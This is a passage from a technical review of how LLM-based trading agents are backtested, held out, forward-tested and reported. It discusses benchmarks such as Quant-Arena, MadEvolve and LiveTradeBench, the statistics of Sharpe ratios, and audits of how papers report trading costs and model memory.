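The program also adds noise to the threshold, so the developer can't work out the exact holdout score from a series of similar versions. With a threshold of 0.04, the method prevented the false 63% result in the experiment with random labels. When 20 of the attributes contained a weak real signal, the analyst could still find it.

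The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, but the number of overfitted versions can grow only with the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) treats this as a limitation and proposes an alternative. The limit matters for trading searches because most of their candidates may be overfitted, and each one the method detects counts toward it.

The bigger problem is that trading data are scarce. A Sharpe ratio isn't an average of scores between 0 and 1, so the operator would have to use a measure such as the share of days on which the agent beats the market. An agent whose returns above the market's have a Sharpe ratio of 1.5 beats the market on about 54% of days, and an agent without skill does so on 50%. A threshold of 0.04 could therefore miss the whole difference between them. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help much, because over one year this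 share has a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

The formal guarantee needs far more data than any market has. To keep 20 answers within 10 percentage points of the truth with 95% probability, and with a budget of one, the theorem requires about 1.1 million independent days, or 4,500 years. Dwork and colleagues say that the settings in their proof aren't meant for direct use, and their experiment used looser ones. Even a hundredfold reduction would leave 45 years. Market conditions change over that time, but the theorem assumes that they don't. For an agent that trades on daily data, a holdout that the operator opens once is more practical.

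### A Sharpe ratio that fell from 3.34 to 0.26

The rule for selling put spreads on a Nasdaq fund on Mondays and Tuesdays shows what a sealed holdout can catch. These are Zhang's results at each stage, with profit shown as a percentage of the gap between the two strike prices.

| Stage | Dates | Trades | Average profit per trade | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | January 2024 – August 2025 | 221 | 5.69% | 2.94 |
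| Validation | August 2025 – February 2026 | 43 | 4.82% | 3.34 |
| Holdout | February – August 2026 | 72 | 0.52% | 0.26 |

The rule had passed every test in the first two stages, so an operator who stopped at validation would have traded it. It then passed eight of nine tests in the holdout. It made a small profit, even with doubled costs or without its best day, but it lost money in one half of the window, and Zhang rejected it.

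The holdout result doesn't prove that the rule was worthless. Over half a year, an annual Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 1.4, so a rule with a true ratio of 2 would score 0.26 or less about 11% of the time. Zhang could still reject the rule because the conditions for passing were set beforehand. Otherwise, it would have been easy to describe eight passes out of nine as a success.

A worthless strategy can also pass a holdout by luck. *A Backtesting Protocol in the Era of Machine Learning* (Arnott, Harvey and Markowitz, 2018) describes one that bought New York companies with S as the third letter of their stock symbol and bet against those with U. It did well from 1963 to 1988 and even better from 1989 to 2015, with an alpha of nearly 6% a year. Thousands of letter combinations are possible, so a few will do well in both halves by chance.

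A sealed test makes such accidents less common, but how much a pass means also depends on how many good agents reach the test. Suppose one in ten frozen agents has a true Sharpe ratio of 1, and the others have no skill. On a one-year holdout with a 5% chance of a false pass, 26% of the skilled agents pass. The share of passing agents that have skill is then

$$\frac{0.1\times 0.26}{0.1\times 0.26+0.9\times 0.05}\approx 37\%$$

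The test also rejects nearly three-quarters of the good agents. To accept 80% of them, an operator needs a holdout of about six years. Arnott and colleagues recommend requiring an economic reason for a strategy before the search begins, which would raise the share of candidates that are good. A reason invented after a good backtest doesn't help, because people can come up with one for almost any result.

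### Quant-Arena

In *Quant-Arena* (October 2026), Qian, Jiang and colleagues gave nine language models the same research task, with the final year of data sealed. Each model wrote a program that ranked 3,042 Chinese stocks every day. The simulator aimed to hold the top 75 in equal amounts and charged trading costs. In the iterative version of the task, a model could test up to five candidates on 2022 and 2023 and revise its code after each result. It then committed to one program, which the evaluator ran once on 2024. In the one-shot version, the model received no performance feedback. The researchers ran each model at every level of reasoning effort it supports, which gave 38 configurations for each version.

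Only 13 of the 38 iterative configurations made a profit, and only one beat the market. That one, GPT-6 Sol at medium effort, returned 18.4%, while holding all the stocks equally returned 17.1% before costs. The best of 38 configurations could easily get a lead that small by luck.

To measure the value of feedback, Qian and colleagues compared each model's best iterative configuration with its best one-shot configuration. Iteration raised the score on the research period by 10.4 points on average and the sealed score by 5.7, so part of the improvement was specific to 2022 and 2023. But they picked the best configurations by a total score that is 70% sealed score, so the sealed year influenced the comparison. Averaging all 38 pairs avoids this and gives gains of 11.5 points on the research period and 7.3 on the sealed year. The average return in 2024 was −12.3% without feedback and −4.0% with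 it. Feedback therefore helped on new data, but the average program was still far behind the market.

Among the best iterative runs, the median gain in research-period return was already 6.5 percentage points by the second candidate and reached only 7.0 by the end. The largest gains came from fixing an obvious fault in a poor first attempt, and such fixes are likely to help in other years too.

The research score depends mainly on

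$$Q = 0.6\,s_{\text{excess}}+0.2\,s_{\text{Sharpe}}+0.05\,(s_1+s_2+s_3+s_4)$$

Each $s$ is between 0 and 1. The last four measure how well the program's rankings predict returns and how little its portfolio changes from day to day. For a program that beats the market by $r$ a year,

$$s_{\text{excess}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{r}{0.3+|r|}\right)$$

so matching the market gives 0.5 and trailing it by 10 percentage points gives 0.375. The research score is $90Q$, plus up to 10 points for using many different kinds of information. The sealed score uses the same types of measures, but Qian and colleagues haven't published the formula. Keeping it secret makes it harder to exploit and also prevents outsiders from checking it.

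The total score gives 30% weight to the research score and 70% to the sealed score. GPT-6 Astra came first with a total of 51.3, although it trailed the market by 6.3 percentage points. The Sol configuration that beat the market had the highest sealed score, 52.2, but its weaker research score put it fourth overall. An operator choosing an agent should ignore the research score, because it rewards fitting the tuning window.

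Astra's lead came from holding cash. After research feedback showed losses of 12.2% in 2022 and 13.6% in 2023, the model added a rule to buy stocks only when the median stock had risen over both the past five and the past 20 trading days. In 2024 the market fell almost 30% by 6 February, and the rule kept Astra out until 28 February. Astra held only cash on 75% of days, so it captured only 16% of the rebound. Astra finished the year up 10.7%.

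The rule first appeared in the fourth of the five candidates, so feedback led to a change that also helped in the sealed year. But 2024 contained only one fall of that size, so the holdout tested the rule only once.

Einsia AI, the company that runs the benchmark, has an interest in the results because it also lists its own proprietary strategy, Kepler-1, which scored 77.6 and gained 93% in 2024. Kepler-1's score is much weaker evidence than the scores of the nine models, because the company controls the sealed test and knows the secret formula, and outsiders can't inspect the strategy.

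The holdout can also leak in other ways. Prices from 2024 are public, and models released in 2026 have probably trained on text about that year. The public leaderboard also shows results for new entries. It limits how many versions an account can submit per day, but a patient developer can still learn which changes would have improved results in 2024.

### Searches whose gains carried over

Some searches do find improvements that last. In *Report2Alpha-Bench*, four models each spent seven rounds turning brokers' research reports into signals for ranking Chinese stocks, with feedback from 2022 and 2023. The benchmark then used a fixed rule to select signals by their results in those years, and scored them on 2024 and 2025 after removing returns due to the market, industries and common styles. A combined Sharpe ratio below 2 scored zero, and a ratio of 6 or more scored 100. The average score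 was 25.4 for signals from the first round and 48.4 for signals from all seven.

GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra gained about 44 and 40 points, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gained 8 and Muse Spark 1.3 gained 1. This difference wasn't visible in the research period, when the selected signals had average Sharpe ratios between 3.7 and 3.9 for all four models. The two GPT models tried more varied ideas in each round, while the other two increasingly adjusted their existing ideas.

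The benchmark's scores exclude trading costs. In half of the 28 runs, the first-round set or the final set was empty and scored zero, so part of the average gain comes from having more candidates to choose from, not only from better ones.

Shin ran three searches on a different problem, how to combine economists' forecasts of euro-area growth. On the search data, all three beat the simple average of the forecasts, with errors 14%, 49% and 19% smaller. On the later holdout, the first two had errors 5% and 19% smaller than the simple average, but the third had errors 9% larger. With only 36 quarters of data, none of these holdout differences was statistically significant. An operator who ran three such searches and kept the one with the best holdout score would again be selecting on the holdout.

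The most striking gains come from the MadEvolve paper of May 2026, in which Kvasiuk and colleagues searched for better ways to trade Bitcoin minute by minute. The searches used 2024 for validation, and the test period ran from January to 10 October 2025. Besides their own system, they tried the coding agent Claude Code, which proposed 200 changes to the same starting strategy.

Claude Code raised the validation profit 7.1-fold, from $82,615 to $583,783. Its strategy then earned $340,326 in the test period, 58% of its validation profit. The starting strategy earned 57% of its own validation profit. Because the test period was shorter, both strategies earned about three-quarters as much per day as in validation. On this measure, the search shows no sign of overfitting.

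The table compares it with MadEvolve's own searches, which changed different parts of the strategy.

| Strategy | Validation Sharpe ratio | Test Sharpe ratio | Share of validation profit kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting strategy | 4.81 | 3.82 | 57% |
| Claude Code | 4.91 | 3.54 | 58% |
| MadEvolve, position size | 4.83 | 4.45 | 51% |
| MadEvolve, order placement | 6.49 | 5.12 | 54% |
| MadEvolve, both | 6.51 | 5.11 | 49% |
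| MadEvolve, both and the forecaster | 8.85 | 5.65 | 39% |

Claude Code's strategy had a lower Sharpe ratio in the test period than the strategy it started from. Its profit rose 7.1-fold, mainly because it traded 9.3 times as much. In Kvasiuk and colleagues' formula, profit before market impact grows in proportion to volume, and the cost of market impact grows faster. By that formula, the starting strategy would have earned about $293,000 in the test period at Claude Code's volume. In another run with a slightly different prompt, Claude Code raised validation profit by only 49% and test profit by 44%.

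### Research or chance?

Kvasiuk and colleagues argue that their system does real research and that its results don't come from trying many strategies until one looks good. Gains from luck should vanish on new data, so test profit should stay flat during a purely lucky search. In the search that changed every part of the program, the leading program's test profit rose from $47,000 to $724,000 as the search went on.

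They also estimate the highest profit the search could have reached by luck. They assume that, by luck alone, profits would follow a normal distribution centred on the starting strategy's profit of $82,600, with a standard deviation of $17,200. The best of 335 draws from that distribution would be about $141,000. The winning strategy made $1.85 million, 103 standard deviations above the starting strategy.

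This calculation greatly overstates the case, because the standard deviation comes from a strategy that traded about one-fifteenth as much, and larger trades also make lucky gains larger. The Sharpe ratio doesn't have this problem, and it rose from 3.82 to 5.65 in the test period. Over nine months, each ratio has a standard error of about 1.1, so the difference between two unrelated strategies has a standard error of about 1.6, only slightly less than the improvement of 1.8. The comparison is more precise if the two strategies tend to win and lose on the same days, but one test period still can't establish whether the improvement was luck. All four MadEvolve searches improved the test ratio, which is encouraging, though they shared the same asset, months and starting strategy.

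The test data may also have influenced the search. Kvasiuk and colleagues limited the number of adjustable parameters after early versions did well in validation but failed out of sample. If that failure was in the 2025 data, the holdout had already influenced the design. Under Dwork and colleagues' rule, one such yes-or-no decision can at most double the chance of a false success, so it would matter less than repeated tuning on the 2025 profits.

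Kvasiuk and colleagues took a more direct second look at the test period when they evaluated the forecaster. MadEvolve had replaced the original three-input forecaster with one that used 77 inputs. With the rest of the strategy unchanged, validation profit rose 2.5-fold, but test profit fell from $46,791 to $27,842. The team then retuned eight trading settings for both forecasters, using only 2024 data. After retuning, the new forecaster earned $159,967 in the test period and the original earned $103,089.

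Retuning was reasonable because the new forecasts were almost five times as large, so the old settings made the strategy take positions that were too big. But even after retuning, both versions had a test Sharpe ratio of 4.15, and the new one had a maximum drawdown of $87,866, compared with $16,782 for the old one. The same forecaster had also now been tested twice on the same months. An operator who explains a failed holdout and tests again has made two attempts, even if the explanation is convincing.

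The largest profits also depend on the simulator. Changing only the order placement raised profit 27-fold in validation and 26-fold in the test period. The simulator fills an order completely whenever the price passes the order's limit within the minute. Its prices also combine several exchanges, so no trader could have traded at exactly those prices. The test period uses the same simulator, so it can't expose a strategy that profits from these simplifications.

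## Run the frozen agent forward in time

Unlike the orders in MadEvolve's simulator, a real order may wait behind others and never trade. A forward test can reveal this kind of problem because it runs the frozen agent on days that haven't happened yet. Those days can't be in the tuning data, and a model with fixed weights can't have learned their outcomes in training.

Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) call the effect of model memory on backtests "time travel" in *Time Travel is Cheating*. They propose DeepFund as an alternative to backtests. In this benchmark, models manage a fund as the market moves. Only six of the 75 papers in Zhang's audit used a live or forward evaluation.

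### Paper trading and real orders

In paper trading, the agent sees live prices but trades with pretend money. The simplest version assumes that every order fills at the quoted price. Some exchanges offer a practice system that accepts orders and simulates their execution, which is closer to real trading. Only trading with real money tests whether someone would take the other side.

*Prediction Arena* (2026) gave six language models $10,000 each in real money to trade on Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026. Grok 4.20 lost 20.0% and GLM-4.7 lost 16.0%. Real orders often failed because nobody would trade at the model's price, while paper orders in the same project always filled. Missed trades can also bias a result. Other traders are most eager to sell to an agent when they know something bad that it doesn't, so its losing orders may fill more reliably than its winning ones.

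In Alpha Arena, the company Nof1 gave six leading models $10,000 each to trade crypto perpetuals (futures contracts with no expiry date) on the exchange Hyperliquid without human intervention. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (2026) points out that trading this way exposes agents to fees and counterparties that paper trading can't reproduce. Of the study's own 2,627 positions, 2,144 were simulated at live prices and only 483 involved real orders. An operator should report simulated and real positions separately.

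A forward test can check fills much faster than it can detect skill. Suppose the simulator assumes a cost of 0.05% per trade, and real costs vary by about 0.2 percentage points from one order to the next. After 100 small orders, the operator would know the average cost to within about 0.04 percentage points. Small orders can therefore reveal a bad cost assumption within weeks, but they don't show how far a large order would move the price.

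### How long it takes to detect skill

Dividing an annual Sharpe ratio by its standard error, which is about $1/\sqrt{y}$ over $y$ years, gives the t-statistic:

$$t \approx \text{Sharpe ratio}\times\sqrt{y}$$

A t-statistic of 2 is a common standard for evidence of skill. After four years, an agent with a true ratio of 1 has an expected t-statistic of 2, but bad luck will leave it below 2 about half the time. It needs about eight years to have an 80% chance of reaching 2.

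| True annual Sharpe ratio | Years until the average t-statistic is 2 | Years for an 80% chance of reaching 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.6 | 11 | 22 |

If the operator's agent really has a ratio of 2.4, about eight months of trading could be enough. But the search could have produced the 2.4 by luck alone, so the true ratio is probably much lower. Suppose the agent has a ratio of −0.5 after three months. The standard error is 2, so the 95% interval runs from −4.4 to 3.4. The operator can't rule out either that the agent is worthless or that it is as good as the backtest suggested.

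As with the deflated Sharpe ratio, the operator should first subtract the returns due to market exposure. Recording returns hourly instead of daily hardly reduces the uncertainty, which depends mainly on how many years the test covers.

Across the backtests in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, the 95% interval for a run's Sharpe ratio had a median width of 3.9, which is what the formula gives for a year of data.

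The operator also has to choose the end date beforehand. A worthless agent can show statistically significant results for a while, and someone who checks every week can stop the test at that point. DX Research Group, a company that ran two large fleets of trading agents, saw one of its p-values go from 0.0067 to 0.19 and then to 0.0277 as data arrived.

### The winner of a short contest

Trading with real money, as Alpha Arena did, doesn't make a contest between six agents less noisy. The winner is still the best of several trials, like the winner of a backtest search. Over one month, an annualised Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 3.5, so the best of six independent agents without skill would average a Sharpe ratio of about 4.5.

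*LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) ran a larger contest with 21 language models over 50 trading days, from 18 August to 24 October 2025. Each model divided one portfolio among 15 US stocks and cash, and another among bets on Polymarket, a prediction market. The prices and news were live, but the trades were simulated. The portfolio formula leaves out trading costs and assumes the agents' trades are too small to move prices.

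All 21 models made money on stocks, with returns between 1.8% and 6.3%. GPT-4.1 came first with a Sharpe ratio of 2.64. Over so short a period, that is only 1.2 standard errors above zero, even before adjusting for the market's rise or for picking the best of 21. If the results had been independent, the best of 21 models without skill would have averaged a ratio of about 4.3. That threshold is too high here because the models held many of the same stocks, which made their results more similar.

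On Polymarket, GPT-4.1 lost 33.7%, and 17 of the 21 models lost money. The models' Sharpe ratios in stocks and on Polymarket had almost no correlation. We would expect this if both rankings were mostly luck, though a model could also be good at stocks and bad at prediction markets.

LiveTradeBench also tests whether the agents' timing matters. It recalculates their returns as if they had held the portfolio they chose several days earlier. If the agents respond usefully to new information, old portfolios should do worse. On Polymarket, the delay lowered returns by about 2 percentage points. On stocks, a two-day delay raised returns by 0.03 points. The paper concludes that the agents weren't guessing at random, but the stock result gives little sign that their daily changes were useful.

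Some live tests are even shorter. *PortBench* (2026) includes a real-time test of six models over 12 trading days in July 2026. A Sharpe ratio measured over 12 days has a standard error of about 4.6.

### Backtest, paper and real money on the same dates

When an agent does worse in live trading than in its backtest, the market may have changed, or the backtest may have been unrealistic. Rerunning the backtest on the live dates helps separate these explanations. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can AI Make Money in Crypto?* with trading programs that chose among ten large cryptocurrencies.

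Researchers tuned 32 methods on data up to the end of 2024 and tested them on 2025. Of the 24 that used conventional machine learning, 23 made money. All eight that used reinforcement learning or language models lost money. The researchers then ran 14 of the methods in an exchange's paper-trading system from 4 June to 21 September 2026. In that run, only two of the eight conventional machine-learning methods made money, while all six of the reinforcement-learning and language-model methods did. Bitcoin fell 7.6% in 2025 and rose 30.4% during the 2026 run, so the change in market direction probably explains much of the reversal. Only three of the 14 methods earned more than Bitcoin.

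Backtest and paper-trading returns over the same dates differed by 6.3 percentage points on average. The backtest understated returns in ten of the 14 cases. The largest gap was for the language model Qwen, which gained 11.4% in the backtest and 37.8% in paper trading.

Fills can't explain the whole gap. Language models' outputs also vary from run to run, and the researchers averaged three backtest runs for each language-model method. The gap averaged 9.0 points for the five methods that used language models and 4.7 for the nine that didn't. Replaying the recorded live decisions in the simulator, as Xue did with two simulators, would isolate the effect of fills.

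On 23 August, the researchers picked the four methods with the highest alpha in paper trading and gave them real money for four weeks. The table shows percentage returns. The results for the first 11 weeks are the return over the whole paper-trading period divided by the return over the last four weeks.

| Method | Paper, first 11 weeks | Backtest, last 4 weeks | Paper, last 4 weeks | Real money, last 4 weeks |
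|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | +34.7 | −2.3 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| XGBoost | +27.1 | −3.6 | +0.3 | −0.8 |
| Qwen | +25.1 | +6.2 | +10.1 | +3.7 |
| TRA | +8.8 | −9.2 | −10.8 | −14.7 |
| Holding Bitcoin | +16.8 | +11.6 | +11.6 | +11.6 |

Three of the four methods had beaten Bitcoin before the researchers chose them, but none did afterwards, even in paper trading. The researchers chose the four by their paper-trading results, so those 11 weeks became a tuning window. The four weeks of real trading are too short to show that the methods have no skill, since a Sharpe ratio over that period has a standard error of about 3.6.

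The average difference between the intended price and the actual price was about six times as large with real money as in paper trading. Paper returns differed from real returns by 2.9 points on average, only slightly less than the 3.2 points for backtest returns. With four methods, that improvement could easily be chance.

Yuan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaCrafter*, also present backtest and "live" results side by side. Their system uses one language-model agent to invent signals for ranking stocks, another to choose signals that suit the current market, and a third to build a portfolio from them. These are the system's annualised results.

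| Market | Backtest return, 2024–2025 | Backtest Sharpe ratio | "Live" return, early 2026 | "Live" Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large Chinese stocks | 18.3% | 1.53 | 5.7% | 0.70 |
| Large US stocks | 12.8% | 1.20 | 9.3% | 0.72 |

AlphaCrafter was the only one of 12 methods with a positive "live" Sharpe ratio in both markets. But the test covered only 56 trading days in China and 61 in the US, so AlphaCrafter's gains were about 1.3% and 2.2%, and each ratio has a standard error of about 2. In the US, LightGBM, a standard machine-learning method, had a ratio of 0.66, almost the same as AlphaCrafter's.

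The word "live" is also misleading. In the May 2026 paper, the agents traded on a simulated exchange in both phases. The "live" phase began in January 2026, but the language models tested came out in February, so the agents can't have traded in real time in January. At least part of the test was therefore a backtest on data from after the models' training cutoffs. Such a test can still control for memory, but it doesn't show how real orders would fill.

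### What two fleets of agents did

*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, by T.J. Barton and colleagues at DX Research Group, has the largest record of deployed agents. The group built both systems described in the paper. The record spans about six months, but the agents traded for only 90 days, with a gap of nearly three months between the two fleets.

In the first fleet, 3,505 accounts traded 12 memecoins (cryptocurrencies based on jokes) with their owners' real money for 21 days from 26 February 2026. Every agent used the same Qwen model. The median account lost about half its value, and 16.2% made a profit. Each trade cost 2.3% in fees, so even a skilled agent would have struggled if it traded often. The agents also tended to act together. On 1 March, 1,544 of them bought the same coin within an hour.

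The second fleet traded perpetuals on Hyperliquid from 8 June to 15 August. About 100 agents were active at a time, mostly with $10,000 of simulated money, alongside a small real-money group. By 26 July they had lost $217,000 in total. Without fees they would still have lost $148,000. The simulated accounts also traded under easier conditions than real ones, because the simulator didn't charge for slippage or funding, the regular payments between holders of perpetuals.

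The software around the model strongly shaped what the agents did. Users set each agent's appetite for risk with a slider from 1 to 5, and each step up raised leverage, the size of a position relative to the money behind it, by about 0.4. The agents hardly adjusted leverage to the market. Barton and colleagues divided 6,400 closed positions into six groups by how volatile the asset had been, and median leverage was 5 in every group. Liquidations, which are forced closures after large losses, rose from 0.7% of positions in the calmest group to 4.3% in the most volatile.

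The assets listed in the prompt also influenced what the agents bought. The prompt showed the three biggest gainers, and agents bought the third-ranked asset 1.75 times as often as the fourth, although the two were in similar market conditions. An operator who changes this list has changed the agent, even if the written strategy stays the same.

Telling the model to think about risk didn't help. One version of the prompt told agents to calculate how far the price could move before liquidation. Those that did so chose positions of the same size as the others but were liquidated more often, probably because they were already trading more aggressively. A mechanical rule that closed each position after a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have improved the average result by 0.39 percentage points. But none of the 16 exit rules that the researchers tried would have made the fleet profitable.

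The agents showed no sign of being able to predict prices. No strategy style, prompt template or group of users had an average profit clearly above zero. Agents often bought after a rise. In the four hours before such a purchase, the asset had gained 1.37% on average, and in the four hours after it, the asset lost 0.07%, which is indistinguishable from no change.

Choosing the agents that had done best so far didn't help either. The rank correlation between agents' results in one period and the next was 0.018. Luck in timing was large enough to hide small differences in skill. When the researchers ran identical agents on schedules 15 minutes apart, one agent in a pair lost $88 and the other gained $21. An operator can measure the effect of luck by running two identical copies of the agent alongside any comparison. If a new version beats the old one by less than the copies differ, the result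 isn't evidence that the new version is better.

In this record, thousands of live accounts traded a great deal without producing evidence of skill. Most of the agents used Qwen models and followed instructions from ordinary users, in two crypto markets, so the results don't rule out that some language model can trade well.

### A test that nobody can repeat

Zhang calls live evaluation the cleanest control for model memory, but Wang objects that each trading day happens only once. A model released next year can't join LiveTradeBench's 50-day contest, and nobody can rerun the contest to see whether GPT-4.1 would win again. *Prediction Arena* had this problem when four newer models started on 6 March 2026. The older models' test ended on 9 March, which left three days for comparing them, and the newer models were only paper trading.

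If the operator saved the live prices and news and replayed them later for a new model, that would be a backtest, and the new model might have learned about those days in training. The saved data would also cover only one kind of market. The crypto methods that did best in 2025 mostly lost money the following summer, so a forward test in one of those periods would have given the wrong impression of their results in the other.

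Both objections are valid, so the two tests suit different uses. Backtests are better for comparing settings, because the operator can repeat them over many periods and with many runs. A forward test is better for checking that the agent doesn't depend on fills it couldn't get in a real market, data that would have arrived too late, or the model's memory of the test period. If real trading costs exceed the profit per trade in the backtest, the operator can reject the agent within weeks. A good quarter is much weaker evidence for the agent than those costs are against it.

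### When the model changes during the test

The language model will probably become unavailable before a four-year test ends, because vendors retire old versions. They also sometimes change the model behind an existing name. If the agent's true Sharpe ratio was 1.5 with the old model and is zero with the new one, a record split equally between them will average about 0.75, which is wrong for both agents.

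Restarting the test after each update is the safest response, but it makes skill harder to detect. If the model changes every six months, an agent would need a true ratio of about 2.8 to reach an average t-statistic of 2 before the next restart.

The operator can avoid this by running a fixed copy of an open-weight model, whose weights no vendor can change. They could also decide beforehand that the agent will always use the vendor's newest model. The combined record is then a fair test of that policy, though not of any one model. Upgrading only after a bad month makes the test unfair, because it gives the operator another attempt whenever the agent is unlucky.

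An unannounced model update can be hard to notice. Barton and colleagues gave models the same recorded market situations three times and required them to trade. Claude Fable 5 changed its choice of asset or direction in 35% of cases, and two Qwen models did so in 90% to 95%. A changed answer therefore doesn't prove that the vendor changed the model. To detect an update, the operator would have to save a set of prompts and run each one many times before the test, then rerun them later to check whether the proportions of the answers had shifted.

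Agents that learn as they trade also change without any update from the vendor. One agent in the second fleet opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that its owner had deleted, and was still citing it three weeks later. The operator of such an agent also has to save every version of its memory during the test. *FORESIGHT-9* (2026) does this with a rebuilt version of AlphaCrafter. The agent completes 40 rounds of research on earlier data before the test begins, and the benchmark publishes the agent's account, memory and working files so that others can trace how it changed.

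## Report the result so that others can judge it

A Sharpe ratio of 2.4 means much less if the operator kept the best of 100 settings than if they tested only one. A reader who sees only the returns can't tell how many settings the operator tested, what the trading costs were, what the model's training cutoff was, or how often the operator used the holdout.

### An audit of 91 papers

Zhang counted how often papers on LLM trading give this information. Before classifying any paper, Zhang fixed the list of papers, ten questions about each, the analysis script and five predictions, and stored them under version control. The 91 papers came from a collection of 233. Most were about trading agents, and some were about benchmarks or systems that search for trading signals. Sixteen contained no trading test, which left 75.

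| What the paper reports | Papers | Share of 75 |
|---|---|---|
| No trading costs deducted | 38 | 51% |
| Costs at a flat rate | 30 | 40% |
| Costs estimated from data | 7 | 9% |
| No control for model memory | 54 | 72% |
| A result corrected for multiple trials | 7 | 9% |
| A comparison with buying and holding or an index | 47 | 63% |
| Public code | 22 | 29% |

The median test window was 12 months, and 18 of the 69 papers that stated a window tested on six months or less. A 12-month test can reliably detect only exceptional skill. Only five papers deducted costs, controlled for model memory and reported the number of trials.

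Two of Zhang's five predictions held. The median window was 12 months or less, as predicted. Zhang also predicted that most papers whose test period was not known to fall after the model's training cutoff would not deal with model memory, and 50 of those 51 papers (98%) had no control for it. The 98% overstates the problem because the group excludes every paper known to have used the most common control, testing after the cutoff, so the 72% in the table is more informative.

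The data did not support the other three predictions. Zhang expected fewer than 10% of papers to report how many strategies they had tried, but 40% gave some count or a corrected result. Excluding counts of repeated runs, the share was still 23%. Zhang also expected higher Sharpe ratios in papers with shorter tests and in papers that ignored costs, but only 13 papers stated a usable ratio in the abstract or conclusion, too few to test either prediction. The rank correlation between the ratio and the length of the test was −0.10, and with 13 papers it needed to be about −0.48 to be significant. The median ratio was 3.46 without costs and 1.62 with them, but only two papers ignored costs.

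Language models classified the papers. A second pass over 18 papers agreed with the first on costs every time, and on model memory and trial counts in 16 cases. But a language model also did the second pass, and two models can make the same mistake, as AQuA's writer and reviewer did. Checking the quotations doesn't solve this, because no quotation can prove that a paper never deducts costs. Zhang builds and sells research tools in this field, and so has an interest in stricter standards. The classifications, quotations and script are public, so anyone can check them.

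### Four reviews that can't be added together

Xu and colleagues reviewed fewer papers but looked for more detail in each. They chose 18 to cover the main designs and judged how well each one documented its defences against six threats. They rated a paper's reporting on a threat "adequate" only if every relevant experiment in the paper met the standard.

| Threat | Papers assessed | Adequate | Partial | Not reported |
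|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing of information and trades | 14 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| Model memory | 16 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| Choice of assets | 14 | 0 | 11 | 3 |
| Trading costs | 14 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Selection of settings, repeated runs | 16 | 0 | 15 | 1 |
| More than one kind of market | 14 | 6 | 6 | 2 |

The last row conflicts with the review's own text, which counts four adequate papers and describes FinCon and another system, TiMi, as partial.

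Two other reviews also counted how many studies report costs. Yao and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Agent Architecture*, found at least partial information about costs or turnover in 14 of 30 studies. According to Zhang, a later version of that review withholds its counts until the authors have validated them, so the 14 is provisional. Xia and colleagues found explicit costs in 47 of 80 studies.

The four reviews' combined figure of 53% (105 of 199 papers, counting partial reports) is meaningless, partly because the reviews overlap. TradingAgents and FinMem, for example, are in both of the smaller samples, so they appear twice in the total.

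The reviews also define cost reporting differently. MarketSenseAI, one of the systems in the sample of 18, deducts 0.05% per trade. Xu and colleagues call this partial reporting because they require a commission and at least one other cost, such as the spread, for full reporting. In Zhang's audit, a flat deduction like this counts as deducting costs. Reviewers can also disagree about whether a paper reports any costs. Xu and colleagues found some cost information in the papers on FinAgent and CryptoTrade, while Yao and Zheng found none in either.

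The result also depends on how reviewers search and how closely they read. In the survey by Xia and colleagues, only one of 19 papers from the first search reported costs, compared with 46 of 61 from the second. Reporting may have improved, but the first search used several databases and the second only one. The team also checked its reading of the papers from the first search more carefully, and says it can't separate these effects.

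None of the four samples was drawn at random, so they can't be used to estimate rates for LLM trading papers in general. In all four, many papers leave out costs. Two also show that tests are short. Xu and colleagues, for example, found that eight of the ten papers with fully dated tests on real prices had no test covering a full, unbroken year.

### A missing number doesn't mean a bad agent

Suppose two papers leave out trading costs. One paper's agent replaces its whole portfolio twice a year, and the other's does so every day. If each purchase or sale costs 0.05%, each replacement costs 0.1%, so the first agent loses 0.2% a year and the second about 22%. A review would give both papers the same label, although the omission matters only for the second.

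A label of "not reported" therefore means that readers can't judge the result, though the agent may still work. Zhang and, separately, Xu and colleagues say this about their own counts. But the omission isn't reassuring, because a developer who finds that a profit survives realistic costs has good reason to publish the calculation.

### Six lines, filled in for TradingAgents

Zhang proposes six lines that every paper on LLM trading should include. The table shows how much of this minimum *TradingAgents* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports for its simulated trading firm.

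| Line | What the TradingAgents paper gives |
|---|---|
| Test dates and number of assets | 1 January to 29 March 2024; results for three stocks |
| Main model, its training cutoff, and whether the test came later | GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o1-preview; cutoffs and exact versions not stated |
| Cost model, and the cost at which the profit disappears | Cannot be determined |
| Number of strategies, prompts or configurations tried | Cannot be determined |
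| A statistic corrected for that number | None |
| Comparison with a benchmark or with matched random choices | Buying and holding, and four technical trading rules |

The paper's description of the test names Apple, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Google as examples, but the results cover Apple, Google and Amazon. The paper doesn't explain why it shows these three. If the developers tested all six stocks and reported the best three, readers would have to correct for that selection too.

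On the second line, *Profit Mirage* gives October 2023 as the end of GPT-4o's training data, so the test would fall safely after that date. This may be why Nguyen and Pham credit TradingAgents with controlling for memory, the only one of their five standards that it meets. Xu and colleagues found nothing about model memory in the TradingAgents paper itself. The exact version also matters because results vary with the model, as Tauric Research, which develops TradingAgents, warns on the project's website. It says they also vary with the temperature setting, the trading period and the quality of the data.

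Xiao and colleagues report Sharpe ratios of 8.21 on Apple, 6.39 on Google and 5.60 on Amazon. The highest was above the range they expected, so they checked the agent's decisions for calculation errors. They concluded that the ratio was high because the agent had few setbacks in the three months tested. They did not test a longer period because each prediction took 11 calls to a language model and more than 20 to other tools.

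Nguyen and Pham suggest that the agent followed rising prices in all three stocks. That could explain part of the results on Google and Amazon, which gained 7.8% and 17.1%. It doesn't fit Apple, which lost 5.2% while the agent gained 26.6%.

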